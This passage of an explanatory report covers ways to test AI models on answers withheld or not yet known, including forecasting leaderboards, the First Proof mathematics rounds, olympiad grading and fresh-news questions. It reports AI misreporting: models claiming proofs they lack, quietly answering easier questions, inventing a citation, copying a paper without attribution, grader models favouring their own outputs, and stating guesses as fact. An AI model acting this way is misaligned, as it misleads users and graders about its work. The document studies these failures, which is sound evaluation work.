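questions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference to 0.01 quadruples the number to 1,764. With 99 questions, as many as the Pros and bots shared in spring 2026, testers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.042 or more.

A smaller standard deviation reduces the number of questions needed. The confidence interval that Dominus gives for the superforecasters implies that their difference from the market price had a standard deviation of only about 0.065, presumably because their forecasts stayed close to the price. With that standard deviation, 83 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02.

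The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The eight versions of the Niger question share a country and a baseline, so they carry less information than eight unrelated questions. If questions come in groups of ten and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.1, testers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many questions, or about 838.

The formula also doesn't account for picking the best entrant after seeing the scores. Suppose 100 entrants are all as good as the market price, and their score differences from it vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.15. After 441 questions, the luckiest entrant would typically appear to beat the price by about 0.018, which is almost as large as the difference the sample was large enough to detect.

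### Where the comparison with human forecasters stands

The claim that AI has caught up on ForecastBench comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. For each leading system, FRI calculated a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a moderate advantage for either side.

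Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, while database questions favour machines that can process a lot of data.

FRI warned that the statistical extrapolation from superforecasters' predictions, which it last collected in 2024, becomes less reliable with time, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals of many systems overlap so much that FRI considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

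Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, objects to comparing steadily improving AI systems with a single round of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although their method normally includes discussion and updating. The company also doubts that market questions test judgement about new situations, and cites one about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that AI teams can make several attempts.

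The age of the human forecasts matters because the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on FRI's correction for difficulty. The benchmark uses the median of 39 superforecasters, which brings some of the benefit of a group without the benefit of discussion. The parity claim therefore applies to superforecasters who answer once, mostly by themselves, and not to a team that discusses a question for weeks.

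The small number of human forecasts is a more serious limitation. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Dominus reports that their average Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market price's, and that Cassi's was 0.0220 better on its own questions. The intervals around these two figures imply that the difference between them, about 0.005, is uncertain by roughly 0.024 either way, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

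After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. This is consistent with FRI, because a system can match the superforecasters without demonstrably beating the market. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the benchmark as the price forecasters had received. The due-date price is ten days newer and slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so the test is harder than described.

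FRI told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems on this leaderboard have tools. This seems a reasonable standard, since a system that can search could look up the current price. FRI has also announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would provide more recent human forecasts. Good Judgment responds that forecasts from another one-off round would become outdated too.

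FutureEval's human forecasts are more recent. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the Pros beat the bot team by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The table gives the bot team's score for each season with a published comparison. The last interval is calculated from the p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
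|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about a quarter of a percent less. The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the further change by summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The summer interval also includes a lead of about six points for either side.

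Individual Pros still do well. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every individual bot, and in summer four did. Average scores can also hide how often each side won and by how much. According to Metaculus, the Pros beat the bot team on 64% of the questions in spring, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, too few to separate entrants of similar skill. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup. The Hindustan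 Times also reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, but selecting a trader for such a high return also selects for luck.

### From a system's score to a single model

Most of the top entries in these rankings are systems, not single models. Cassi's system divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several models forecast, and then uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The score measures how the whole system performed during the test period and can't be used to work out how accurate any one of its models is.

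Metaculus comes closer to testing single models with its own bots, which use the same prompt with different models and stay unchanged for a season. Their scores still depend on how long the model is set to reason. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points against the other Metaculus bots when set to reason at length and 4.6 at its standard setting. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs that compared the same model at two settings. Comparing an old model at one setting with a new model at another would not separate the effect of the setting from progress between releases.

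To evaluate one model, testers would need to fix its version, prompt, reasoning setting and search tool, keep market prices away from it, and ask several hundred questions from separate periods. A good result would show that, on questions like these, the model's probabilities were on average closer to the outcomes than those of the forecaster it competed with. It wouldn't show that any single forecast was reliable. Nor would it show that the model's explanations were sound, because a model can give a bad reason for a good probability. Most people who use a forecast will read the explanation, and a score calculated from the probability alone cannot show whether it helped or misled them. To find out, testers would also have to record raters' judgements of the explanations before the outcomes are known.

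## Research results and problem solutions withheld until models have answered

Researchers who have solved a problem but not yet published the solution can test a model within days, without waiting for events.

The authors first write out their full answer. So that others can later check that it hasn't changed, they can deposit it with a third party or post it in encrypted form, as the First Proof mathematicians did. If those mathematicians had altered a solution after seeing the models' attempts, it would no longer have matched the encrypted file. While the answer is secret, testers collect and lock the models' responses. The authors then release the answer on a date they announced beforehand.

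Since the answers are supposed to be nowhere on the internet, models can be allowed to search it freely. Abouzaid and colleagues allowed unrestricted searches, which brought the test closer to the way people use these systems. When models can search, protection against leaked answers depends on the authors keeping the answers secret as well as on the model's release date.

### The precedent in protein research

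Structural biologists have tested computer predictions in this way since 1994. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) asks research groups to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their sequences (the order of their building blocks). *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape by experiment tell the CASP organisers before releasing it to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The organisers publish only the sequence, and the groups submit their predictions. Independent assessors then use standard measures to compare the predictions with the shape found by experiment, without knowing who made which prediction.

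In the 2024 round, 56 groups supplied 101 targets and 110 groups returned more than 128,000 submissions, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. For all but two targets, the experiments gave the positions of the atoms. A computer can therefore measure how far a prediction is from the answer, but most answers from language models are much harder to mark.

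CASP also shows why withholding the answers makes a surprising result easier to believe. In 2020, the AI system AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single protein chains, often about as accurately as experiments. Nobody could say it had seen the answers, because they weren't public yet.

The method depends on a supply of unpublished results. *Some of the most interesting CASP11 targets* (2016) acknowledges that CASP would have been impossible without the laboratories that provide its targets. In it, some of the scientists who had supplied targets checked whether the predictions reproduced the features they considered most interesting. A prediction can score well overall but still be wrong about the part of a protein that matters most to the people studying it.

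### Predicting the results of experiments

The same design works for experiments in other fields. Researchers run a study, withhold the result, ask a model to predict it, and then publish. Most work on such predictions so far has used a weaker version, in which the results are already public but newer than the model's training data.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) did this for AI research. Its system predicts which of two research ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), performed better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers took ideas and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and keeping 1,585 human-checked pairs for the test. On pairs about language processing, the system picked the winner 64.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It beat human experts by a large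 margin in a comparison that included both their majority vote and the best expert on each topic.

The test papers appeared after the base model's stated cutoff, so the result depends on that date, which is a weaker bound than the release date. The researchers also tried the system on unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI agent. This test is cleaner because no papers about those ideas existed for the model to have read. The researchers also ran a series of tests for shortcuts, such as preferring the more complicated idea, and found no sign that the system relied on them.

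A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards and trained small models to pick the winner of each pair. Leaderboards are a convenient source because they record which idea won. But they are usually public, so anyone who builds a test from them still has to show that the results are newer than the model.

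The best-known earlier example is BrainBench, from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each item has two versions of an abstract from a recent issue of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, the original and one with an altered finding. Human experts chose the version they thought was real. For the models, the testers calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice and used the difference between the two perplexities as its confidence. The models did better than the experts, and both were more often right when they were confident.

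Perplexity is especially sensitive to contamination. If a model's training data included an abstract, the original version will have lower perplexity even if the model could not have predicted the finding. The abstracts were recent but already published, so this design gives less protection against contamination than withholding the results would.

*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on backwards text also did very well on BrainBench. A model can apparently learn the patterns in neuroscience abstracts without reading them at all like a human, which makes a high score harder to interpret. BrainBench also produces no explanation for a rater to judge, so to compare raters' approval with correctness, testers would have to ask the model which finding is real and why.

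### Olympiad problems, marked within hours

Organisers keep contest problems secret until the day, but solutions appear on public forums soon afterwards. Testers therefore have to work quickly or use only models released before the solutions appeared.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. The contest has six problems, each worth seven points, and requires complete proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. The four graders had been on national olympiad teams or had reached the last stage of selection, and two of them marked each problem independently. The contest publishes no official solutions, so they wrote marking schemes based on forum solutions they had checked.

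The researchers eventually tested eleven models. The 28 May version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 12.6 out of 42 points (30%). Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 (25%), o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven scored 2.0 or less. Of the top four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so its score is the best that the release date protects from contamination. Some of the later models' answers were also not fully anonymous to the graders.

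The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The main exceptions were two attempts by o3, which said it could not give a rigorous proof. Yet only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks, so a model's claim to have found a proof was almost no evidence that it had.

Petrov and colleagues also tried replacing the human graders with three models, each given the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave far too many points. o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human graders gave them 0.9. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human marks, but relative to those marks it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than it gave the others.

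These scores soon went out of date. OpenAI reports that in July 2025 one of its models scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest and graders were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

### First Proof's three rounds

Contest problems differ from those mathematicians meet in research, so the First Proof team used questions from its own work. The project has held three rounds.

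| | February 2026 | May–June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | anyone | the organisers | the organisers |
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems graded | none officially | 4 | 5 |
| Graders | informal online discussion | about 30 experts | about 30 experts |
| Problems solved by at least one system | no official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

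On 4 and 5 February, before releasing the first ten questions, the mathematicians tried them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. Scientific American reports that the models could produce confident proofs for every problem, but that only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. The mathematicians' own comments are slightly more favorable. On the sixth question, GPT-5.2 Pro gave a smaller, correct result, along with a statement that it could not find the answer. The last part of Gemini's claimed proof was too vague to check.

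Some of the failures looked like successes because the model had answered an easier question. The second question requires a single function that works with every object of a certain kind, but in some attempts the model built a different function for each object. This easier version has a well-known solution, and the model didn't always mention the change.

The organisers did not grade the outside attempts or check how much human help they involved, so the exact number of correct attempts is unknown. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* counts eight problems that Google and OpenAI at least partly solved, compared with three for the public.

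OpenAI first thought six of its proofs were probably correct, but one of them, the proof of problem 2, was faulty. This is the only count of proofs first believed and then found faulty that the published record supports. It may not be final, because OpenAI says only that the other five have a high chance of being correct. The company also admits that it did not properly control its process. Its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems.

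In the second round, experts graded 39 proofs. In the verdicts that Abouzaid and colleagues published, 17 passed: five were essentially flawless and 12 needed minor revisions. Another three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team in Zurich and Aarhus, produced proofs for nine problems, and six passed. (A harness is software that calls one or more models many times and checks their work.) ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used without a harness, had five proofs pass, as did a harness from UCLA built on the same model. A harness from Princeton had one proof pass, though its developers reported technical faults during the run.

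Before the test, the people who wrote each problem had also recorded how hard they thought it was. The time they had needed to solve it was a poor guide to whether the AI systems would succeed. All four systems solved problem 7, which had taken a few hours. But two also wrote essentially flawless proofs for problem 6, which had taken four to five months of serious effort, while none made substantial progress on problem 4, which had taken one mathematician about two weeks, working on it a third of the time.

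The third round gave systems a reason not to bluff. Referees scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing got zero. If a proof is either completely right (1) or completely wrong (−1), and its chance of being right is p, the expected score for submitting it is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so submitting pays only if the proof is more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results, counting a score of 0.5 or more as correct. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, and MerLean, another harness, four. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Siege, an Anthropic harness that uses Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs, of which three were correct. That is 60% of its submissions, compared with 70% for Astra, so holding back half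 its answers did not clearly make the rest more reliable.

Ten problems are enough to distinguish a system that solves seven from one that solves none, but they can't establish that ProofCouncil is better than Astra. If two equally good systems had different results on only two problems, there would be a 50% chance that the same system did better on both.

### How the answer can leak

The answer to the first question of the first round was already public because its author, Martin Hairer, had posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. The leak didn't help the model much because the test required a full argument. If the graders had checked only the final yes-or-no answer, the sketch would have been enough. A talk or an early draft can also reveal an answer, so First Proof accepts only answers that have never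 appeared in any public forum.

Trying out the questions on AI models can leak them. In the first round, the authors switched off the option that lets companies train on users' conversations, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. In the second round, they used only services that retain no data. They also had to promise not to discuss the problems with any other AI system beforehand.

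This trial run also affects the scores. None of the models in the second round's trial solved any of the ten remaining problems, though each had only 30 minutes per attempt. One of those models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Princeton harness relied on, so the harness was tested only on problems its own model had already failed to solve. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't in the trial because the organisers couldn't use it without data retention. A fair comparison requires trying the questions on all of the models or on none.

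A more common difficulty is that an unpublished problem may be close to a published one. First Proof's ninth question was a variant of a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published with colleagues in 2024. On the tenth, the best model solution was better than the one its author, Tammy Kolda, had prepared. She then searched for the model's main idea and found it in an existing paper. Neither model had seen the answer to its question, but both problems measured the ability to find and adapt known work as well as the ability to invent something.

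Richard Schwartz adapted Problem 2 of the second round from his own proof about the shortest possible Möbius band, a strip of paper joined into a loop with a half twist. He expected a good graduate student who knew that proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, whereas someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it by translating his argument. One followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the letters he used as labels, without citing it, so a rater who didn't know the paper would have credited the model with a remarkable idea.

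How much a published proof helps a model probably depends on the task. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science and split them by whether the result first appeared online before or after the model's assumed cutoff. GPT-5.5 solved 10.1% of one group and 11.0% of the other at one reasoning setting, and 12.8% and 10.0% of the same groups at a higher setting. Neither group was consistently easier, so there is no sign that the model had memorized many of the older proofs. With about 200 problems in each group, the test could have missed a difference of a few points, but not one as large as the 30-point gap between GPT-5.4's results on older and newer news questions.

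### When the answer key is wrong or incomplete

An answer fixed in advance can still be wrong or incomplete. For the second round of First Proof, an expert refereed every human solution before the test and some authors revised theirs, but the answer to Problem 3 was still incomplete. The problem asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. Its authors could prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected that it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil missed the connection to a famous conjecture on which their proof relied, but it proved the inequality for a different set of values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and some of its results appeared to be new. The referees passed its solution, though a grader who only compared it with the authors' answer would probably have marked it wrong.

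With experiments, the problem is harder to notice, because the key is whatever the researchers reported, and some reported findings are false. Suppose a model picks the truly better of two methods 70% of the time, but 10% of the published comparisons name the wrong winner. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model's measured accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

and some of its apparent mistakes are correct. The errors may also be related. If journals prefer striking results, a model that has learned this preference will predict published findings better than it predicts the truth. Withholding a result does nothing about either problem. Repeating the experiment before scoring the models would help, at the cost of the speed that makes this method attractive.

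### Why proofs still need expert graders

A wrong proof can be hard to recognise even for people who know the subject. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an invalid proof that Aletheia, a Google system, produced for First Proof's seventh question, and calls the proof's fatal error "highly concealed". The researchers wanted to give a checking program based on GPT-5.4 a fair chance of finding the error, so they removed a second argument that depended on the first and spelled out an assumption that specialists take for granted. Without these changes, the program was likely to object to something harmless.

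In the second round of First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a supposedly complete proof of problem 5 that misquoted a known theorem. The theorem guarantees a property almost everywhere, but the proof needed it everywhere. The organisers noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. For problem 4, the model cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author that was essentially the statement it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem. Checking the citation takes a few minutes, but a rater who trusted it would have found the rest of the argument faultless.

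Good writing was no guide to correctness either. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 was generally clear, but it had only a vague paragraph for the hardest step. One referee found the UCLA harness's correct proof of problem 6 quite difficult to check line by line. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees in the third round therefore scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Separate scores matter to anyone who uses graded proofs to measure how often other raters approve of wrong answers, because a single overall mark would combine correctness with writing quality.

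Expert referees also disagreed over whether ProofCouncil's proof of problem 8 deserved rejection or major revisions, because it relied on a claim that was probably true but that nobody had proved. To separate minor from major revisions, the organisers told referees to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to repair the error without checking the repair. The rule is sensible but leaves room for judgement, and a test that marks answers only as right or wrong still needs a cutoff.

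The method therefore takes a lot of expert work. The second round took about 30 experts for 39 proofs, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year. Once the answers are out, nobody can reuse the questions as a withheld test. Grading with language models takes less expert work, and the developers of a system called Ansatz used one to mark its answers to the third round's problems after the solutions had appeared. They describe these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs. Such grading can check whether a model reached the right conclusion, but the model's proof may still be wrong.

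## Facts that came into being after release

Testers can mark an answer about who won last week's election with one look at the published result, whereas experts need days to mark a withheld proof. Prices, appointments, match scores and official statistics work equally well, as long as they date from after the model's release and are public when testers ask.

Such a question tests whether a model with search finds a current source and reads it correctly, and whether a model without search acknowledges that it cannot know the answer. If the model without search names a winner and expresses no doubt, it is presenting a guess as knowledge, even if the guess turns out to be right. A guess labelled as one, such as "probably the incumbent, about 60%", is as appropriate as "I don't know".

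### From weekly quizzes to fresh news

Starting in June 2022, *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022), an early test of this kind, posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, taken from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Over the first year, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44.9% right without documents, 66.5% with articles from a Google search, and 43.9% with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the old documents did not help. The researchers, using Google, answered 96.7% of a sample correctly. When the search results did not contain the answer, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated one.

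FreshQA, another early test, keeps the same 600 questions and updates the answers as the world changes. Many of these answers change slowly, so a model can often get them right from memory. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) therefore write new questions from recent news every quarter. Their human-checked set has 200 questions about events in November and December 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. Answering one usually takes several searches.

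| Model | FreshQA, search off | LiveNewsBench, search off | LiveNewsBench, search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 10.0% | 84.5% |

The two models that did best on the fresh questions without search did worst with it, so the two conditions measure different abilities. The scores in the last column also depend on the search software. For those scores, all four models used the researchers' own program, which allowed five searches and five page visits. GPT-5.2 rose to 90.0% when it used OpenAI's search service instead, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40.0% with Anthropic's.

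A model also has to use its search tool when it needs to. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, each with the extra option "Not enough information to answer". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of them and got 83% right. Mistral Small's search tool almost always worked, but the model used it on only 39 of 191 questions, and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times and gave 20 wrong answers.

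GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched almost every time when the question contained a hint such as "recent" or a year, but only about 80% of the time when it didn't.

### Daily Oracle

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes Daily Oracle, which turns each day's news into questions phrased as forecasts. One asks for the starting price range of Google's Pixel 8a phone as of May 2024.

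Every day the software picks six articles from mainstream American news outlets, three at random and three on hot topics. A language model summarises what is new in each article. It then writes two yes/no questions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no", and two multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. The article's publication date counts as the resolution date. Finally, a language model gives each question 0 to 2 points on seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have known the answer earlier, and the software keeps questions that score at least 13 out of 14.

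The researchers tested eight models closed-book on 31,510 questions covering January 2020 to December 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The paper reports falls of 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative. Both cover the whole five years, so they mix dates before and after the models' cutoffs.

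Accuracy fell with time, but often without a sharp break at the cutoff. Five of the models had stated cutoffs, which gives ten comparisons across multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in only six. The clearest effect was in GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy, which fell by an average of 4.2% a year before its stated cutoff of April 2023 and 18.5% a year after it. On yes/no questions, however, GPT-4's decline slowed after the cutoff, from 5.8% to 2.0% a year.

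Some of the fall comes from the scoring. The prompt told models to give a definite answer, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Mixtral 8x7B, which refused 14% to 28% of the time, averaged only 36% on yes/no questions in 2024, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This rule makes scores comparable, but it is unsuitable for studying bluffing because it counts an admission of ignorance as an error.

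Dai and colleagues also gave the models the article each question was based on, which turns the task into reading comprehension. Accuracy then approached 90%, but for most models it still declined as the articles became more recent.

Paleka and colleagues object that many of the answers can be guessed from the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones. It was given no articles and could not have known the events. Their main text reports over 80% accuracy on the yes/no questions, but their appendix reports up to 80% on the four-option ones, which would be much more striking. When they rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option questions right.

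One likely reason is that news stories rarely report that something didn't happen. One Daily Oracle question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have said "almost certainly not". But someone who knew the question came from a news story would have correctly guessed "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. The matching "no" questions only partly fix the problem.

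DeBERTa was trained on Daily Oracle questions, unlike the eight models, so its score doesn't prove that they used the same shortcuts. Most of the eight ended up close to chance on yes/no questions. Shortcuts that stayed the same over the years also couldn't explain a decline. The downward trend is therefore better supported than any single accuracy figure, and a high score on these questions is poor evidence of foresight.

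### Old facts, easy guesses and changing answers

A new article can be about an old fact. One Daily Oracle question was how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 would cross, which astronomers had worked out years before. Roughly a tenth of the RealTime QA questions needed no recent information. One of these, from the week Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, was when the browser first appeared. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found the same problem in some of the claims used to test automated fact-checking.

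Other facts are new but easy to guess. *LiveNewsBench* includes a question about which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers. GPT-5.2 correctly inferred without a search tool that it was the CIA, based on the agency's history of covert operations abroad. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test without search, models that answered rather than abstaining were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. Testers could try the questions on an older model and drop those it gets right.

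The answer key may be wrong from the start. One of Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions relied on a premiere dated "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but that day was a Tuesday. A human reviewer for *LiveNewsBench* rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. Automatic graders also make mistakes. *LLMLagBench* gives the example of asking when the boxer George Foreman died (March 2025). A model that replies that he is still alive could get a high mark because that sounds reasonable.

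Sources also change after the test. Paleka and colleagues point out that websites update pages without changing the publication date, and that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a model that correctly reports what Enron first announced could be marked wrong. The same can happen with any revised official statistic. Testers can avoid this by specifying which edition of the figure they want.

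Some answers are correct only briefly. *CRAG* (2024) sorts questions by how quickly their answers change, from share prices, which change within seconds, to birth dates, which never change. It counts an answer as correct if it was true at the time of the search. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) pairs each question with a small program instead of a stored answer. During the test, the program works out which date "yesterday" refers to, opens the relevant website and extracts the current answer.

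### Do models admit what they cannot know?

*LLMLagBench* instructed models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. For events after the last drop in each model's knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 95% and Grok 4 77%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% of the time, and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. All the models had the same instruction, so the differences in refusal rates come from the models.

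Pathirage and Srijomkwan's prompt was less explicit, but every question offered the "not enough information" option. The table shows how the models answered without search. The counts of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Chose "not enough information" | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77% | 37 | 10 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70% | 47 | 13 |
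| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 63 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 73 | 28 |
| Mistral Small | 43% | 78 | 35 |

On general-knowledge questions, none of the five chose that option more than 0.5% of the time, so all of them could partly distinguish questions they could answer from those they couldn't. But the question format has a large effect. The same version of Mistral Small refused nearly all of the *LLMLagBench* questions about 2025, where it had to write its own answer and was explicitly allowed to say "I don't know". Multiple choice also hides whether a model is presenting a guess as fact, because the model can't indicate how confident it is.

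Accuracy alone would rank these models in the wrong order for this purpose, since the more accurate one was hardly more trustworthy. In *LLMLagBench*, Mistral Small attempted only 15 answers about 2025, all of them wrong. A version that had received further training got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff and zero on 81% of them.

A response that admits ignorance can also contain false claims. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and examined 64 responses in which they declined to answer. Eleven of these still included false or invented details about related concepts. Facts newer than the model differ from concepts that don't exist, but graders should read the whole response in both cases.

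Bluffing is harder to notice if the question has no date in it. *LLMLagBench* asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, but the model relied on outdated American standards with higher thresholds. It did not mention that its information might be old, so someone who didn't know the rules would have seen nothing wrong with the answer.

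### Testing whether raters accept a bluff

None of these tests asked people whether they approved of the answers, so any method for doing so is an inference from the tests.

Testers would collect little-known facts from after the model's release, such as the result of a local election in another country. They would ask the model about them without search, in the words of an ordinary user, neither demanding a definite answer nor inviting "I don't know". Raters would then judge the responses without looking anything up. Some raters will already know some of the facts from the news, so testers should ask which ones they knew and exclude those judgements. Raters should also know only what a normal user knows about the model. If they learn that it had no search tool and predates the event, they will recognise every specific answer as a guess.

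Testers would then compare approval of specific answers stated as fact, guesses labelled as guesses, and admissions of ignorance. The false-approval rate covers only wrong answers, so guesses stated as fact that turn out to be correct need a separate count.

The comparison matters because training on raters' approval could teach a model to guess. Suppose raters approve every specific answer and reject every "not enough information". On Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions, Mistral Small would win approval 57% of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 24%, although Mistral Small gave 35 wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 10. Real raters are probably less extreme and may well prefer an honest "I don't know" to an answer that looks doubtful, and the test would show how often they do.

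## How long answers take to arrive

ForecastBench uses questions about events between a week and ten years away. The last answers will arrive long after most people have stopped using the model that made the forecasts, so testers have to decide how many answers are enough to judge the model.

### Resolution schedules

According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute publishes a new entry's forecasts after one day, begins to resolve them after 14 days and adds the system to the main leaderboard after 50 days. By July 2026 the institute also had a preliminary leaderboard, which lists a system once 225 of its database questions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

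FRI waits 50 days before ranking a model because it takes about that long to estimate the model's performance reliably, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to enter the ranking on 20 October. The order can still change after that. Dominus cites an FRI analysis in which only about 70% of the top quarter on market questions stayed in the top quarter.

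Superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 had resolved and 33 (37%) were still open. Only one of the 57 had resolved since March. The database questions from the same round had eight resolution dates, five of which had passed. The other three are in 2027, 2029 and 2034.

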